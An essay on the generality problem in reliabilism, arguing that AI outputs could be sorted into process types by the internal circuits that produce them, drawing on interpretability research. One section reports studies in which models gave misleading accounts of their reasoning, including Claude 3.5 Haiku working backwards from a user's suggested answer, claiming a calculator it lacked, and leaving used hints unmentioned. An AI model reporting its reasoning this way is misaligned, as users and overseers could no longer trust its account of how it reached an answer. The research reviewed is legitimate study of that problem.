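# Internal mechanisms as the criterion for individuating AI process types

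## Track records, process types and what can be seen inside a network

A track record is a set of past outputs that somebody has checked and a count of how many were correct. People rely on track records when they cannot check an answer themselves. They trust a laboratory or a weather service, for example, because its earlier answers proved correct. This inference works only if the new answer comes from the same kind of process as the old ones. A surgeon's good results with knee operations do not give people a reason to trust her tax advice.

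That condition is hard to check for artificial intelligence. A single neural network can write verse, add up columns and answer medical questions, and nobody can tell from its answers alone how many kinds of process go on in it. Each output also comes from a process that belongs to many kinds at once, and those kinds differ in how often they give correct results. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the generality problem, which they first met in the theory of justified belief, decades before language models became a concern. One proposed answer for AI is to sort outputs by the internal parts of the network that produced them. Researchers in a field called interpretability are learning to identify those parts.

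### Process reliabilism and the generality problem

Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) is its classic statement. It starts with wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which produce unjustified beliefs and are wrong much of the time. Perception, memory and good reasoning are mostly right. The more reliable the process, the better justified the belief. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far off, because close looks are more reliable. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

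Goldman defined a process as an operation that maps inputs to outputs, and he saw that it has to be a type. A process token produces one output from one input at one time. That output is either right or wrong, so a figure such as "80% correct" can apply only to a process type, which can have many tokens. His theory therefore judges a particular belief by the reliability of the type of process that produced it. He also saw a problem with this, since a type defined narrowly enough has only one token, which makes it completely reliable or completely unreliable. He thought that ordinary people define process types broadly, but admitted that he could not state the rule they follow.

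Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned this worry into the standard objection. In their example Smith, who has good eyesight and knows the common trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The process token is the sequence that runs from light reaching her eyes, through neural events, to the belief. It is an instance of visually initiated belief formation, which is fairly reliable. It is also an instance of judging that a maple is near from a characteristically maple-like look, which is much more reliable, and of naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, window glass), which is generally unreliable. All these descriptions are true. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a survey of the theory, adds vision on a Tuesday afternoon and forming a belief about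 a maple while wearing clean Converse shoes. No one thinks the shoes matter, but excluding them still leaves several plausible types with different reliabilities.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. It must be principled, with a general rule for picking the relevant type, since anyone can pick a convenient one case by case. They compare a theorist without a rule to a tipster who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then names the suitable features after each race. The rule must also give defensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. Finally, it must stay within the spirit of reliabilism. This rules out a theory with just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", because justification would then depend only on the evidence. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak" and reject, among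 others, William Alston's suggestion that psychology identifies one real type for each belief. Reliabilists have kept trying, most fully in Jack Lyons's proposal to type processes by their algorithms and the variables that affect them.

A person deciding whether to trust a machine can't avoid this problem, even if she has no stake in the analysis of justification and doesn't think that machines have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes an argument that the problem arises for any theory on which someone can trust a conclusion because she knows it came from a reliable way of reasoning. She would be trusting the machine on those grounds. The same entry also gives a more reassuring example. Geraldine sinks over 80% of her shots at the local gym, and her friend Henry can see that she has a reliable technique without being able to describe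 it. This is enough as long as Geraldine keeps shooting at the same hoop. If she moves to a windy outdoor court, Henry needs to know much more about what she does to judge whether her technique will still work.

### What a record estimates

The move outdoors brings in a second choice. Reliabilists must also specify, as Conee and Feldman point out, the situations over which a type's successes count. For their own purposes they borrow an answer from Alston: a type is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations people typically encounter. So a type has no reliability by itself. It has one relative to a range of inputs, and the notation should show both:

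R(T, D) = the probability that an output of type T is correct, given that its input comes from D.

Here T is the process type and D is a distribution of inputs, meaning a range of cases and how often each occurs. Suppose a record holds n checked outputs, of which k were correct. Once T and D are specified, k/n estimates R(T, D) if all n outputs came from a process of type T and their inputs are a fair sample from D.

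Suppose a model has checked the sums on 10,000 routine invoices and made 50 errors, so it was right 99.5% of the time. If the invoices were a random sample, the usual 95% margin runs from about 99.4% to 99.6%, so the record is large enough to give a precise estimate. Suppose also that 9,000 of the invoices used one currency and produced 10 of the errors, while 1,000 mixed two currencies and produced the other 40. If the next invoice mixes currencies, the success rate is 99.5% when the process is classed as checking invoices, but 96% when it is classed as checking mixed-currency invoices. Both figures come from the same counts, so the counts can't be used to choose between them. The choice of D, the distribution of inputs, matters just as much. In an office where half the invoices mix currencies, the same model would be right about 97.9% of the time, even though it handles each kind of invoice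 as before.

The model is then used to check drug doses. A prescription calls for 15 mg per kilogram, the child weighs 18 kg, the chart shows 270 mg, and the model has to confirm or reject that figure. Its output will belong to all of the following types.

| Type | Records of that type | Estimate for the dose check |
|---|---|---|
| Any output of this model | 10,000 | 99.5% |
| Checking a written figure by arithmetic | 10,000 | 99.5% |
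| Checking a calculation that mixes units | 1,000, if currencies count as units | 96% |
| Checking a medical quantity | None | None |
| Checking a figure where an error could kill | None | None |
| An output of the mechanism that checked the invoices | 10,000 if the dose check uses it too, otherwise none | 99.5% or none |
| An output produced on a Tuesday | About 2,000 | About 99.5% |
| This very output | Itself, once somebody checks it | 100% or 0% |

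The last two rows repeat the cases of the Converse shoes and the one-member type. A sensible person might say any of the others in a meeting about whether to deploy the model, and they range from near certainty to no information. Even the rows with a number depend on D including prescriptions, and invoices are not a sample of prescriptions.

The choice of process type would be less pressing for many instruments. A kitchen scale weighs flour and medicine in the same way, because the purpose of the weighing doesn't affect the spring. A language model takes in the whole text, which usually indicates how much harm a wrong output could do, for example by including a drug's name and a child's weight. Training could in principle leave a network with one process for cases that look important and another for cases that look routine, and the process for important cases might be better or worse. A record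 of 10,000 invoices would then let us estimate the reliability of only the routine process, and adding more invoices wouldn't change that. The record also wouldn't show that there were two processes, since every entry would come from the routine one.

A system's scores are poor evidence of how it produces them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate this with a test of whether a subject can follow another person's false beliefs. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, performed on such tests about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the required inference the same, and performance dropped significantly. The first scores were real, but "reasoning about beliefs" was probably the wrong type of process to infer from them. Although the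 model is long out of date, this mistake is easy to repeat.

### Components, features and circuits

If scores do not reveal the process, researchers can look inside the network. On the account Millière and Buckner take from the philosophy of science, a mechanism consists of parts, their causal interactions, and the organisation through which they produce some phenomenon. To find out whether one part causes something, a researcher changes that part, holds the rest fixed and watches for a difference. Neuroscientists can do this only crudely, but in an artificial network researchers can inspect and change every internal number. The word "mechanistic" has drifted in meaning, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of it, including one that covers any work on language-model interpretability. The narrow use, which requires causal claims about what happens between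 input and output, is the one that matters for sorting processes into types.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and predicts the next token in these steps:

1. Each token becomes a long list of numbers that encodes what the token is and where it stands in the text.
2. That list starts a running total at the token's position, which researchers call the residual stream.
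3. The text passes through a series of layers. In each one, components take in the running totals, compute something and add the result back.
4. After the last layer, the network turns the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

There are two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each earlier position a share of attention and copying information from those with a large share. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Learned numbers called weights determine what every component computes. The weights are the same for an invoice and a prescription, but the activity they produce differs, so using the same network for both doesn't establish that the process is the same.

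We can describe this activity by component or, in finer detail, by neuron, a single unit inside an MLP block. Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns of activity that each stand for something. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of these patterns and rewrites any activity as a sum of a few entries. Finding a feature does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond, where a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it.

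A circuit is a sparse subgraph of the network, meaning a small set of components, neurons or features and the connections between them, that recovers most of the network's behaviour on a task. Different search methods can find different circuits for the same task, so a claim about "the circuit" for a task should include the method used to find it.

### How researchers find a circuit: the case of the missing name

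The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is to finish a sentence that names two people and then mentions one of them again, such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John gave an apple to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on this task at about 80%. Reliability figures also depend on what counts as correct, which presumably explains the difference, since it is easier for the correct name to outscore one other name than every other token.

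The main technique was patching. The researchers ran the model on a normal sentence and replaced the activity of one head with that head's activity on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap between the two logits shrank, the head had been carrying something the task needed. They used a refined version, path patching, which swaps the activity only along chosen routes, so that a head's direct effect on the output comes apart from its effect through other heads. Starting at the output and working backwards, they arrived at an account that is easier to follow forwards:

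1. Duplicate-token heads, working at the second "John", detect that the name has already occurred. A further group, called induction heads, does the same job by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from both occurrences of "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

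Wang and colleagues tested the steps separately. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, for instance, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

The direction of the swap affects which parts the experiment finds. They used noising, which puts activity from the scrambled sentence into a normal run. Denoising puts activity from a normal run into a scrambled one. If two parts are both necessary, noising finds both because spoiling either one ruins the output, but restoring only one has no effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review of such pitfalls that if either part would suffice alone, denoising finds both and noising misses them.

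Patching parts one at a time is slow in a large network, so researchers can use attribution scores to estimate what patching would do. For each part, they multiply the difference between its activity on the two inputs by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activity. A few passes through the network give estimates for every part. Because sensitivity can change between one input and the other, a method called EAP-IG averages it over several intermediate points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG to extract circuits from the same model at the level of components, neurons and features. Since the scores are estimates, careful researchers confirm the important ones by intervening on those parts.

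Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. They do this by ablation, which means removing a part's activity. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from the crude method of setting the activity to zero, perhaps because later parts rely on a normal background level. They instead substituted the part's average activity over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name plays which role. Faithfulness is how much of the full network's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated this way. Their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the original gap between the logits. However, the MLP blocks stayed active, and the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first layer are ablated, so the 87% also depends a good deal on MLP computation that the circuit does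 not explain.

The circuit was highly faithful but still missed something. When the researchers ablated all the name-mover heads together, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. They therefore tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full network and checking whether both were affected equally. They were when the heads were chosen at random or by category. But a search for the worst combinations found sets of heads whose removal produced a difference of up to 3.09 between circuit and network, which is 87% of the original gap. The circuit therefore describes well how the network usually does the task, but doesn't reliably predict what the network would do under some kinds of damage.

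A sketch of the mechanism suggested a weakness that a record of 100,000 successes and failures on the original sentences did not. If the network finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% before. When they added a sentence about John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers grant that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the attention heads process them.

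## The case for typing outputs by the mechanism that produced them

Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small gets some sentences right, and then found others that it often gets wrong. To decide whether a track record applies, one could generalize from this and assign two outputs to the same process type if the same mechanism produced them. Under this rule, the network's record on invoices counts in favour of the dose check if and only if the network uses the same parts in the same way for both tasks, however similar or different the tasks look.

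Philosophers proposed versions of this rule for human minds long before anyone could inspect the internals of a language model. They were mostly guessing about the mental mechanisms, but they worked out what the rule has to include.

### From Goldman's conjecture to Beebe's three conditions

Goldman left the choice of type open in 1979. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), he conjectured, "without full confidence", that the type that counts is "the narrowest type that is causally operative in producing the belief token in question". The requirement that the type be "causally operative" excludes types defined by Tuesdays or Converse shoes, since neither affects how Smith comes to believe that there is a maple outside. The requirement that it be the "narrowest" excludes types as broad as vision, which would put a glimpse at dusk on a par with a long look at noon. But Goldman did not explain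 how to tell how narrow the type should be. Many details of the light reaching Smith's eyes affect what happens next, and a type that included all of them might have only one member.

Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, thought that Goldman had the solution but overlooked it. Goldman had defined a process as an operation that maps inputs to outputs, and such an operation is already general. Suppose Smith has a habit of believing that she is looking at a maple when she sees leaves of a certain shape. The habit covers every tree with such leaves, so the process type consists of all the beliefs the habit would produce, and nobody has to choose the type. Alston also excluded events outside the mind from the process, such as light passing through the window, because he thought that justification depends on how people handle the input they get.

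This works only if there is a fact about which habit Smith used. She could have recognised the maple by its leaves, its outline, its bark or some combination, and each method would have led her from the same view of the tree to the same belief. Alston assumed that she actually used one of these methods, and he called this assumption psychological realism. He wrote that if there is no such fact, reliabilists may as well "pack their bags and go home", but he did not try to prove the assumption.

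Alston also acknowledged that we can't observe a habit operating in someone's mind with an instrument, but we can test people. If Sam concludes that John will come to the party, we can give Sam other arguments, some with the same logical form and some without, and see which conclusions he draws. Alston saw two weaknesses in this method. Sam might use a habit once and never again, so later tests would miss it. And however many explanations we eliminate, others will still fit Sam's answers.

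James Beebe's *The Generality Problem, Statistical Relevance and the Tri-Level Hypothesis* (2004) was more specific about what two process tokens must have in common. They must solve the same information-processing problem, use the same procedure or algorithm, and run on the same cognitive architecture. (Beebe added a statistical clause, which narrowed the types so far that all and only true beliefs were justified.) When all the outputs come from one network, they share an architecture, so the third condition does not distinguish them. The first condition is not much help either, because people can describe invoices and doses as one problem or as two. The typing therefore depends mostly on the algorithm, and neither Beebe nor Alston explained how to tell one algorithm from two.

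### Lyons's algorithms and parameters

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap comes from Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019). He sets aside the question of which environment matters, the D in R(T, D), and asks only what T should be. His answer begins with the difference between a function, which pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm, which is a step-by-step way of computing a function. Multiplication is one function, and he gives three algorithms for it:

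- Look up the product in a very large table.
- Start from zero and add the first number to a running total as many times as the second number requires.
- Use the method that children learn at school: multiply digit by digit with a small table, shift each row one place to the left, and add the rows.

All three give the same answers when they work properly, so a list of correct products can't show which one somebody used, but the time taken can help. Repeated addition takes longer as the numbers get larger, and the school method takes longer as they gain digits, but the large table doesn't slow down in either case. Psychologists make a similar distinction when they argue that people have two routes for reading a word aloud, one that looks up the whole word in memory and one that converts letters to sounds.

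A description such as "the school method" is incomplete because each step is a function that someone could compute in several ways. One pupil might remember that six sevens are forty-two, while another adds up six sevens. Lyons therefore asks for a complete algorithmic characterization, which breaks each step into further steps until every step is an operation the hardware performs directly. Two process tokens use the same algorithm if their complete characterizations are the same.

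But this is too broad for judging beliefs. A person might recognise trees with the same algorithm in good light and bad, sober and drunk, and we'd still trust some of the resulting beliefs more than others. So Lyons adds what he calls parameters, referred to here as "processing parameters" because engineers use "parameters" for a network's weights. A processing parameter is a general variable that affects processing in a lawlike way over a wide range of inputs, such as mood, attention, the contrast of the image on the retina or the number of distracting objects in view. Some affect reliability through the inputs, as when dim light gives the algorithm more of the blurred images it handles badly. Others add noise, as drunkenness may. A heavy mental load can push people from a careful algorithm to a quick one. When the visual system estimates distance from several cues, the importance it gives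 each cue is also a processing parameter.

Under the full rule, two process tokens belong to the same type if and only if they have the same complete algorithm and the same values for all their processing parameters. The day of the week is not a processing parameter, since no psychological law connects it with how people see. Nor is the truth of the belief, which results from the processing and has no influence on it.

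Dividing functions too finely could make this account empty. A function is a set of input–output pairs, so anyone can split it into smaller sets and call each one a function. Recognising dogs then becomes one process and recognising cats another. If the splitting continues, every belief gets its own type, and each type is again either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Lyons calls this the threat of trivialization.

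Lyons blocks it by requiring what he calls unitariness. A function is unitary with respect to a mechanism if the mechanism can compute it and no part of the mechanism could by itself compute any part of the function. If no injury could destroy someone's ability to recognise dogs and leave her ability to recognise cats, the two abilities use one algorithm. Lyons admits that this is a well-educated guess for dogs and cats, because nobody has done the experiment.

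The scheme gives sensible results in some cases. A man who "multiplies" two numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, but he isn't justified in believing the answer, because the same process would get almost every other product wrong. Other results are harder to accept. Suppose a birdwatcher uses one good algorithm for all birds and, unknown to her, it regularly misidentifies a few species. Lyons holds that her beliefs about those species can be as justified as the rest, since "species" is not a processing parameter. Lyons may be right about her justification. But someone who needed to know whether a particular bird was one of those species would want the error rate for that species, and people who rely on a machine are usually in that position.

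The main attraction of the scheme is that, in Lyons's words, "the relevant type is determined by the theory, not by the theorist", which answers Conee and Feldman's complaint about the tipster who names the winning features after the race. The best evidence that Lyons means this is that the scheme led him to conclusions he didn't want. For example, it implies that beliefs based on some hallucinations are unjustified even when the experience is just like normal seeing. Lyons at first found this implication "appalling" and considered giving up the project. He later defended the implication on the grounds that such experiences arise from fear or madness by a process that is likely to mislead. But a theory can force conclusions on its author and still be wrong. The scheme also can't yet be applied as strictly as intended, since nobody can write down the complete algorithm by which Smith recognises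 a maple.

### Applying the scheme to a network

No published work seems to defend this way of typing AI outputs explicitly. The closest view is computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a computer's results if a reliable computation produced them. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an early statement of the view, is about simulations that are too complicated for anyone to follow. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, ascribes reliability to an algorithm as a whole, and in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) the process is a computational process used for some task, such as finding fractures in medical images. That amounts to typing outputs by system and task, which doesn't settle how to type them when one system performs one task in two ways. Yet Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic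 Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a common reason for studying circuits is that many algorithms can solve the same task.

The mechanism view of AI outputs is therefore a reconstruction based on a rule from Lyons's scheme and evidence from circuit research. It has three parts.

A circuit takes the place of the algorithm. An algorithm is a procedure, so the circuit must include what the attention heads do as well as which ones are important. The account of how GPT-2 small finds the missing name comes much closer to this than a bare list of heads, because it describes the step each group of heads performs. Two outputs would share an algorithm if the network produced both by the same steps, performed by the same components.

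Arithmetic provides an example close to Lyons's own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks with 30 million features, many of which a person can interpret, and then traced which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the model itself.

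When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses something like a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found no sign that it had used that method. So a model's description of its own working is not reliable evidence of the algorithm it used.

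The table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in contexts that don't look like sums, including when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, the next cost in a column of accounts and the publication year of a journal volume. In the journal example, the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This gives some support to the hope that a record from invoices could apply to medicine, because the same part does the same job in very different subjects. However, the model must first recognise that a journal's volume number and founding date are things to add, and the researchers do not know how it does this. Predicting the journal's year and doing a plain sum share a step, but Lyons requires the complete algorithm to match.

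The second part of the reconstruction replaces psychological variables with variables inside the network. Lyons himself prefers internal variables. In the version of his view that he develops furthest, the lamp in the room matters only because it affects the information that reaches the visual system. By the same reasoning, some internal activity caused by a child's weight in a prompt might be a processing parameter for a language model, but the presence of the weight in the prompt is not. Candidates include how sharply attention picks out the relevant numbers and how strongly a feature for the user's opinion is active. Researchers could test a candidate by raising and lowering it across many kinds of input and checking whether the processing changes in a regular way. Temperature, which controls how randomly a system picks among probable next tokens, is a closer match for drunkenness, although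 it acts after the network has finished its calculation. Lyons could borrow his laws from psychology, but researchers would have to establish most of the laws for networks themselves, perhaps separately for each model.

Ablation then replaces injury as the test of unitariness. To find out whether a network checks invoices and doses with one mechanism, we can ablate parts of the invoice circuit, one at a time and in groups, and measure performance on both tasks. If removing some part ruins the invoice checks and leaves the dose checks intact, the two do not depend on exactly the same mechanism. Lyons's definition also calls for the opposite experiment, in which we keep one part, ablate everything else and see whether that part can still handle some of the cases. Both experiments are worth doing, because the backup name movers in GPT-2 small showed that a network can lose an important part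 and still perform almost as well. The results will often be percentages, although Lyons's test requires a yes or a no.

In some ways this scheme suits networks better than the minds for which Lyons designed it. Neuropsychologists who want to know whether a person can lose one ability and keep another have to look for patients with the right injuries, which are rarely confined to one mechanism. Researchers can damage a network in thousands of ways and restore it each time. If the weights, the input and any random choices have been saved, they can also rerun the computation that produced a particular output and intervene on it as often as they like. This removes Alston's first difficulty, that Sam might use a habit once and never again. It also reduces the second, because explanations that fit all of the model's answers can still predict different results from an intervention.

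Being able to inspect a model's internals does not guarantee understanding them, though. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. No one could therefore use that method to type every output by its mechanism.

### What the mechanism adds to the 99.5%

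Suppose researchers nonetheless manage this for the model that checked the 10,000 invoices, and find two mechanisms. Mechanism A computes the sum and compares it with the written total. Mechanism B estimates the total from the invoice's general appearance and approves the written total if it is close enough to the estimate.

| Mechanism | Invoices | Errors | Reliability | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
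| A: computes the sum | 9,000 | 9 | 99.9% | 99.81% to 99.95% |
| B: guesses a plausible total | 1,000 | 41 | 95.9% | 94.5% to 97.0% |
| Both | 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% | 99.4% to 99.6% |

This split differs from the earlier one between one currency and two. Some single-currency invoices may have gone to B, and some mixed-currency ones to A. An accountant sorting invoices by what is written on them might never arrive at these two groups.

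The overall figure is an average of the two, and its value depends on how often the model uses each mechanism:

R(model, D) = w × R(A, D_A) + (1 − w) × R(B, D_B)

Here w is the share of cases that A handles, and D_A and D_B are the ranges of inputs that go to A and B. In the record w is 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 95.9% = 99.5%. Once we know which mechanism produced an output, the estimated chance that it is right changes from 99.5% to 99.9% for A or 95.9% for B. An error is therefore 41 times as likely in an output from B as in one from A.

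The breakdown is also useful before the model starts a new job. If A would handle only 40% of the cases there, and each mechanism stayed as reliable as before, the model's overall reliability would fall to 97.5%. Nobody could work that out from the 50 errors alone. A company could also have a person check all of B's outputs. That person would reread a tenth of the invoices and see 41 of the 50 errors. If the dose check turned out to use neither A nor B, the company would learn before a child was given the drug that it had no record of how reliable the check was.

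Knowing how B works also shows what its success depends on. B can be right most of the time because most invoices are correct. Suppose it approved all 1,000 totals it saw, and 41 of them were wrong. Its 95.9% accuracy would then reflect how careful the invoice writers had been. On 1,000 prescriptions of which 300 had wrong but plausible doses, the same mechanism would be right 70% of the time. An auditor could discover this without looking inside the network, by checking whether all 41 errors were wrong totals that the model had approved. But she would have to think of that check, which is obvious once she knows how B works.

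For the child's dose, a mechanism that does the calculation will confirm the chart's figure of 270 mg, and so will one that only checks whether the figure is plausible. Both outputs are correct, but the second is correct by coincidence, like the answer of the man who adds instead of multiplying and still gets 2 × 2 right. The second mechanism would probably also have confirmed an incorrect figure of 290 mg.

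### The hint that made a model work backwards

Lindsey and colleagues found something much like mechanism B in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared three answers that the model gave after writing out its working, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed it finding the square root of 64, and its written working matched its internal computation.

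The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of any real computation, so it was apparently guessing, though the researchers add that their method could have missed something. In the other version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step in the model's working was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that the model divided the user's 4 by this 5 to get 0.8, which it then gave as the value of the cosine. A reader would see a calculation running from the cosine to the answer, but the model had started from the user's answer and worked backwards.

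Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers suppressed the features for the 4, the 5 and the division, and the model moved away from 0.8. In the second, they changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's working ended at the suggested number each time. In the square-root problem, the model kept finding that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

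If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. A marker could have recorded that step as a successful calculation by the model. But the reliability of working backwards depends on how often users are right and has little to do with the model's ability to calculate. A company whose users were nearly always right would collect an excellent record, though that record would be no guide to how the model would do when a user was wrong and wanted it to catch the mistake.

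The example illustrates the mechanism view well, but it is only one example. The researchers built the prompts themselves and had a good idea of what they would find. They also could not explain why the model attended to the hint, because their method does not trace the causes of attention. A full account of the process type would need to include those causes, since they determine whether the model calculates, guesses or works backwards.

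Later research suggests that the effect is common but takes different forms. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, an Anthropic study of two models from early 2025, gave them hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looked for the hint inside three open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, by training probes (classifiers that read information off a network's activity) on the residual stream at the end of the written reasoning. The probes could recover which answer the hint had favoured even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. With one kind of hint, the probes could read the favoured answer from Qwen's activity early in the reasoning, less well in the middle, and well again near the end, as if the model returned to the hint just before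 answering. Accuracy was lower for Llama, so different models may handle hints by different mechanisms. However, a probe can't show that the model used the information.

An unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the written reasoning is a sham, either. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argue that in some of these cases the reasoning is just incomplete, since a short text can't record everything a network does. In some of their settings, giving models more room to write raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90%. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a plausible explanation of how this could happen. A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to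 bring up next, and the hint pushes some of them in the same direction.

Lyons's scheme covers both kinds of case, as his discussion of a human version shows. The philosopher Chris Tucker had objected that a person's eyesight might be reliable overall but fail on the rare occasions when she badly wants to see something. Reliabilists would then have to call her wishful beliefs justified. Lyons replies that desire is at least a processing parameter, and may sometimes trigger a different algorithm. Either way, wishful seeing is a separate process type with its own reliability, so the reliability of ordinary seeing doesn't justify wishful beliefs. Haiku's division of 4 by 5 looks like a different algorithm. A hint that nudges many small choices looks more like a processing parameter, whose value can be high or low.

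The second kind makes it harder to compile a track record. Someone who knew that a model had worked backwards on 200 of 10,000 answers could count those separately. But if hints influence nearly every answer to some degree, and each degree makes a different type, few of the 10,000 answers will belong to exactly the same type as the next one. Lyons suggests grouping such values into ranges, which theorists can fix in advance and for all cases so that nobody can adjust them to get the verdict they want. He doesn't work out how wide the ranges should be.

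## The case for typing by inputs, evidence or statistics instead

Some philosophers think people can decide whether a track record applies without knowing which circuits produced the outputs. They would look at how similar the new input is to the old ones, what evidence the user has, which features of a case predict errors, or how people built and tested the system. If they are right, the practical gain is large, because a company can already compare two invoices, while nobody can yet sort 10,000 outputs by circuit.

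### Reliability over nearby inputs

A person might believe whatever an image classifier outputs about pictures she can't see. Philosophers treat this as a kind of testimony, and according to one argument about it, we should change D, the range of inputs, and leave the process type alone.

The argument begins with how badly such a classifier does over all the inputs it could receive. It got more than 90% right on test images that its designers had kept out of its training. But most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, and classifiers rarely have an option to answer "I don't know". They can also fail on realistic pictures. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues showed a classifier vehicles in unusual positions, and it got 97% of the possible poses wrong. It mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough and a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. The world can also change after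 training ends. Some fraud detectors treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but such purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud when the pandemic began.

Still, most of us would say that the user can be justified in believing the classifier about an ordinary photograph of a dog. So either her belief belongs to a narrower process type, or its reliability depends on a smaller range of inputs. The argument rules out narrower types because the user always reads the output and believes it, and the classifier follows the same steps for every input. By Lyons's rule, all these beliefs then belong to one type. The argument therefore limits the range of inputs instead, in two ways.

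The first limit is that the cases must be similar to the actual input. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were right about 99% of the time for white men, but only 65.3% of the time for the group they classified worst. If the input is a white man's face, the cases that count are mostly similar faces, which the system handles well. The variations must be plausible, such as a slightly different nose rather than a third eye.

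The second limit is the content of the output. Image classifiers are good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising printers. The record for "this is a hammer" should therefore include the cases where the system answered "hammer" and those where it should have.

This second limit greatly changes the accuracy figures for the invoices. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 totals were wrong, and that the model caught 55 of them, missed 45 and rejected 5 correct totals, which makes the same 50 errors as before. For the output "this total is right", the model was correct in 9,895 of 9,945 relevant cases, or 99.5%. For "this total is wrong", there are 105 relevant cases (60 rejections and 45 misses), and the model was correct in 55 of them, or 52%. The second figure is a useful warning to a company that relies on the model to find mistakes. But an accountant looking at a rejection wants to know what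 share of rejections were right, which is 55 of the 60, or 92%. The 45 misses don't bear on her question, so it's not obvious that they should count against her belief.

The argument also includes three safeguards against choosing a flattering range: nobody may pick a range because the process does well there, the range must have some minimum size, and the success must not be accidental. Henderson and Horgan give an example of accidental success. A woman who saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, now calls every yellow building a barn. She happens to be in a district where all the yellow buildings are barns and the others are fakes, so she is right every time, but only by luck. A classifier that learned from thousands of similar faces isn't lucky in that way. However, the argument lacks an exact account of what makes success non-accidental and how large the range should be.

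Peter Graham's account of justification suggests another way to set the range, using the normal circumstances in which a process acquired its function. For a trained network, these would presumably resemble its training data. But training data can leave out ordinary cases, as it did with many of the faces. The designers' intentions are no better a guide, because a system may do less than they hoped or, like GPT-3, more than they expected.

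### Whether a network runs one algorithm

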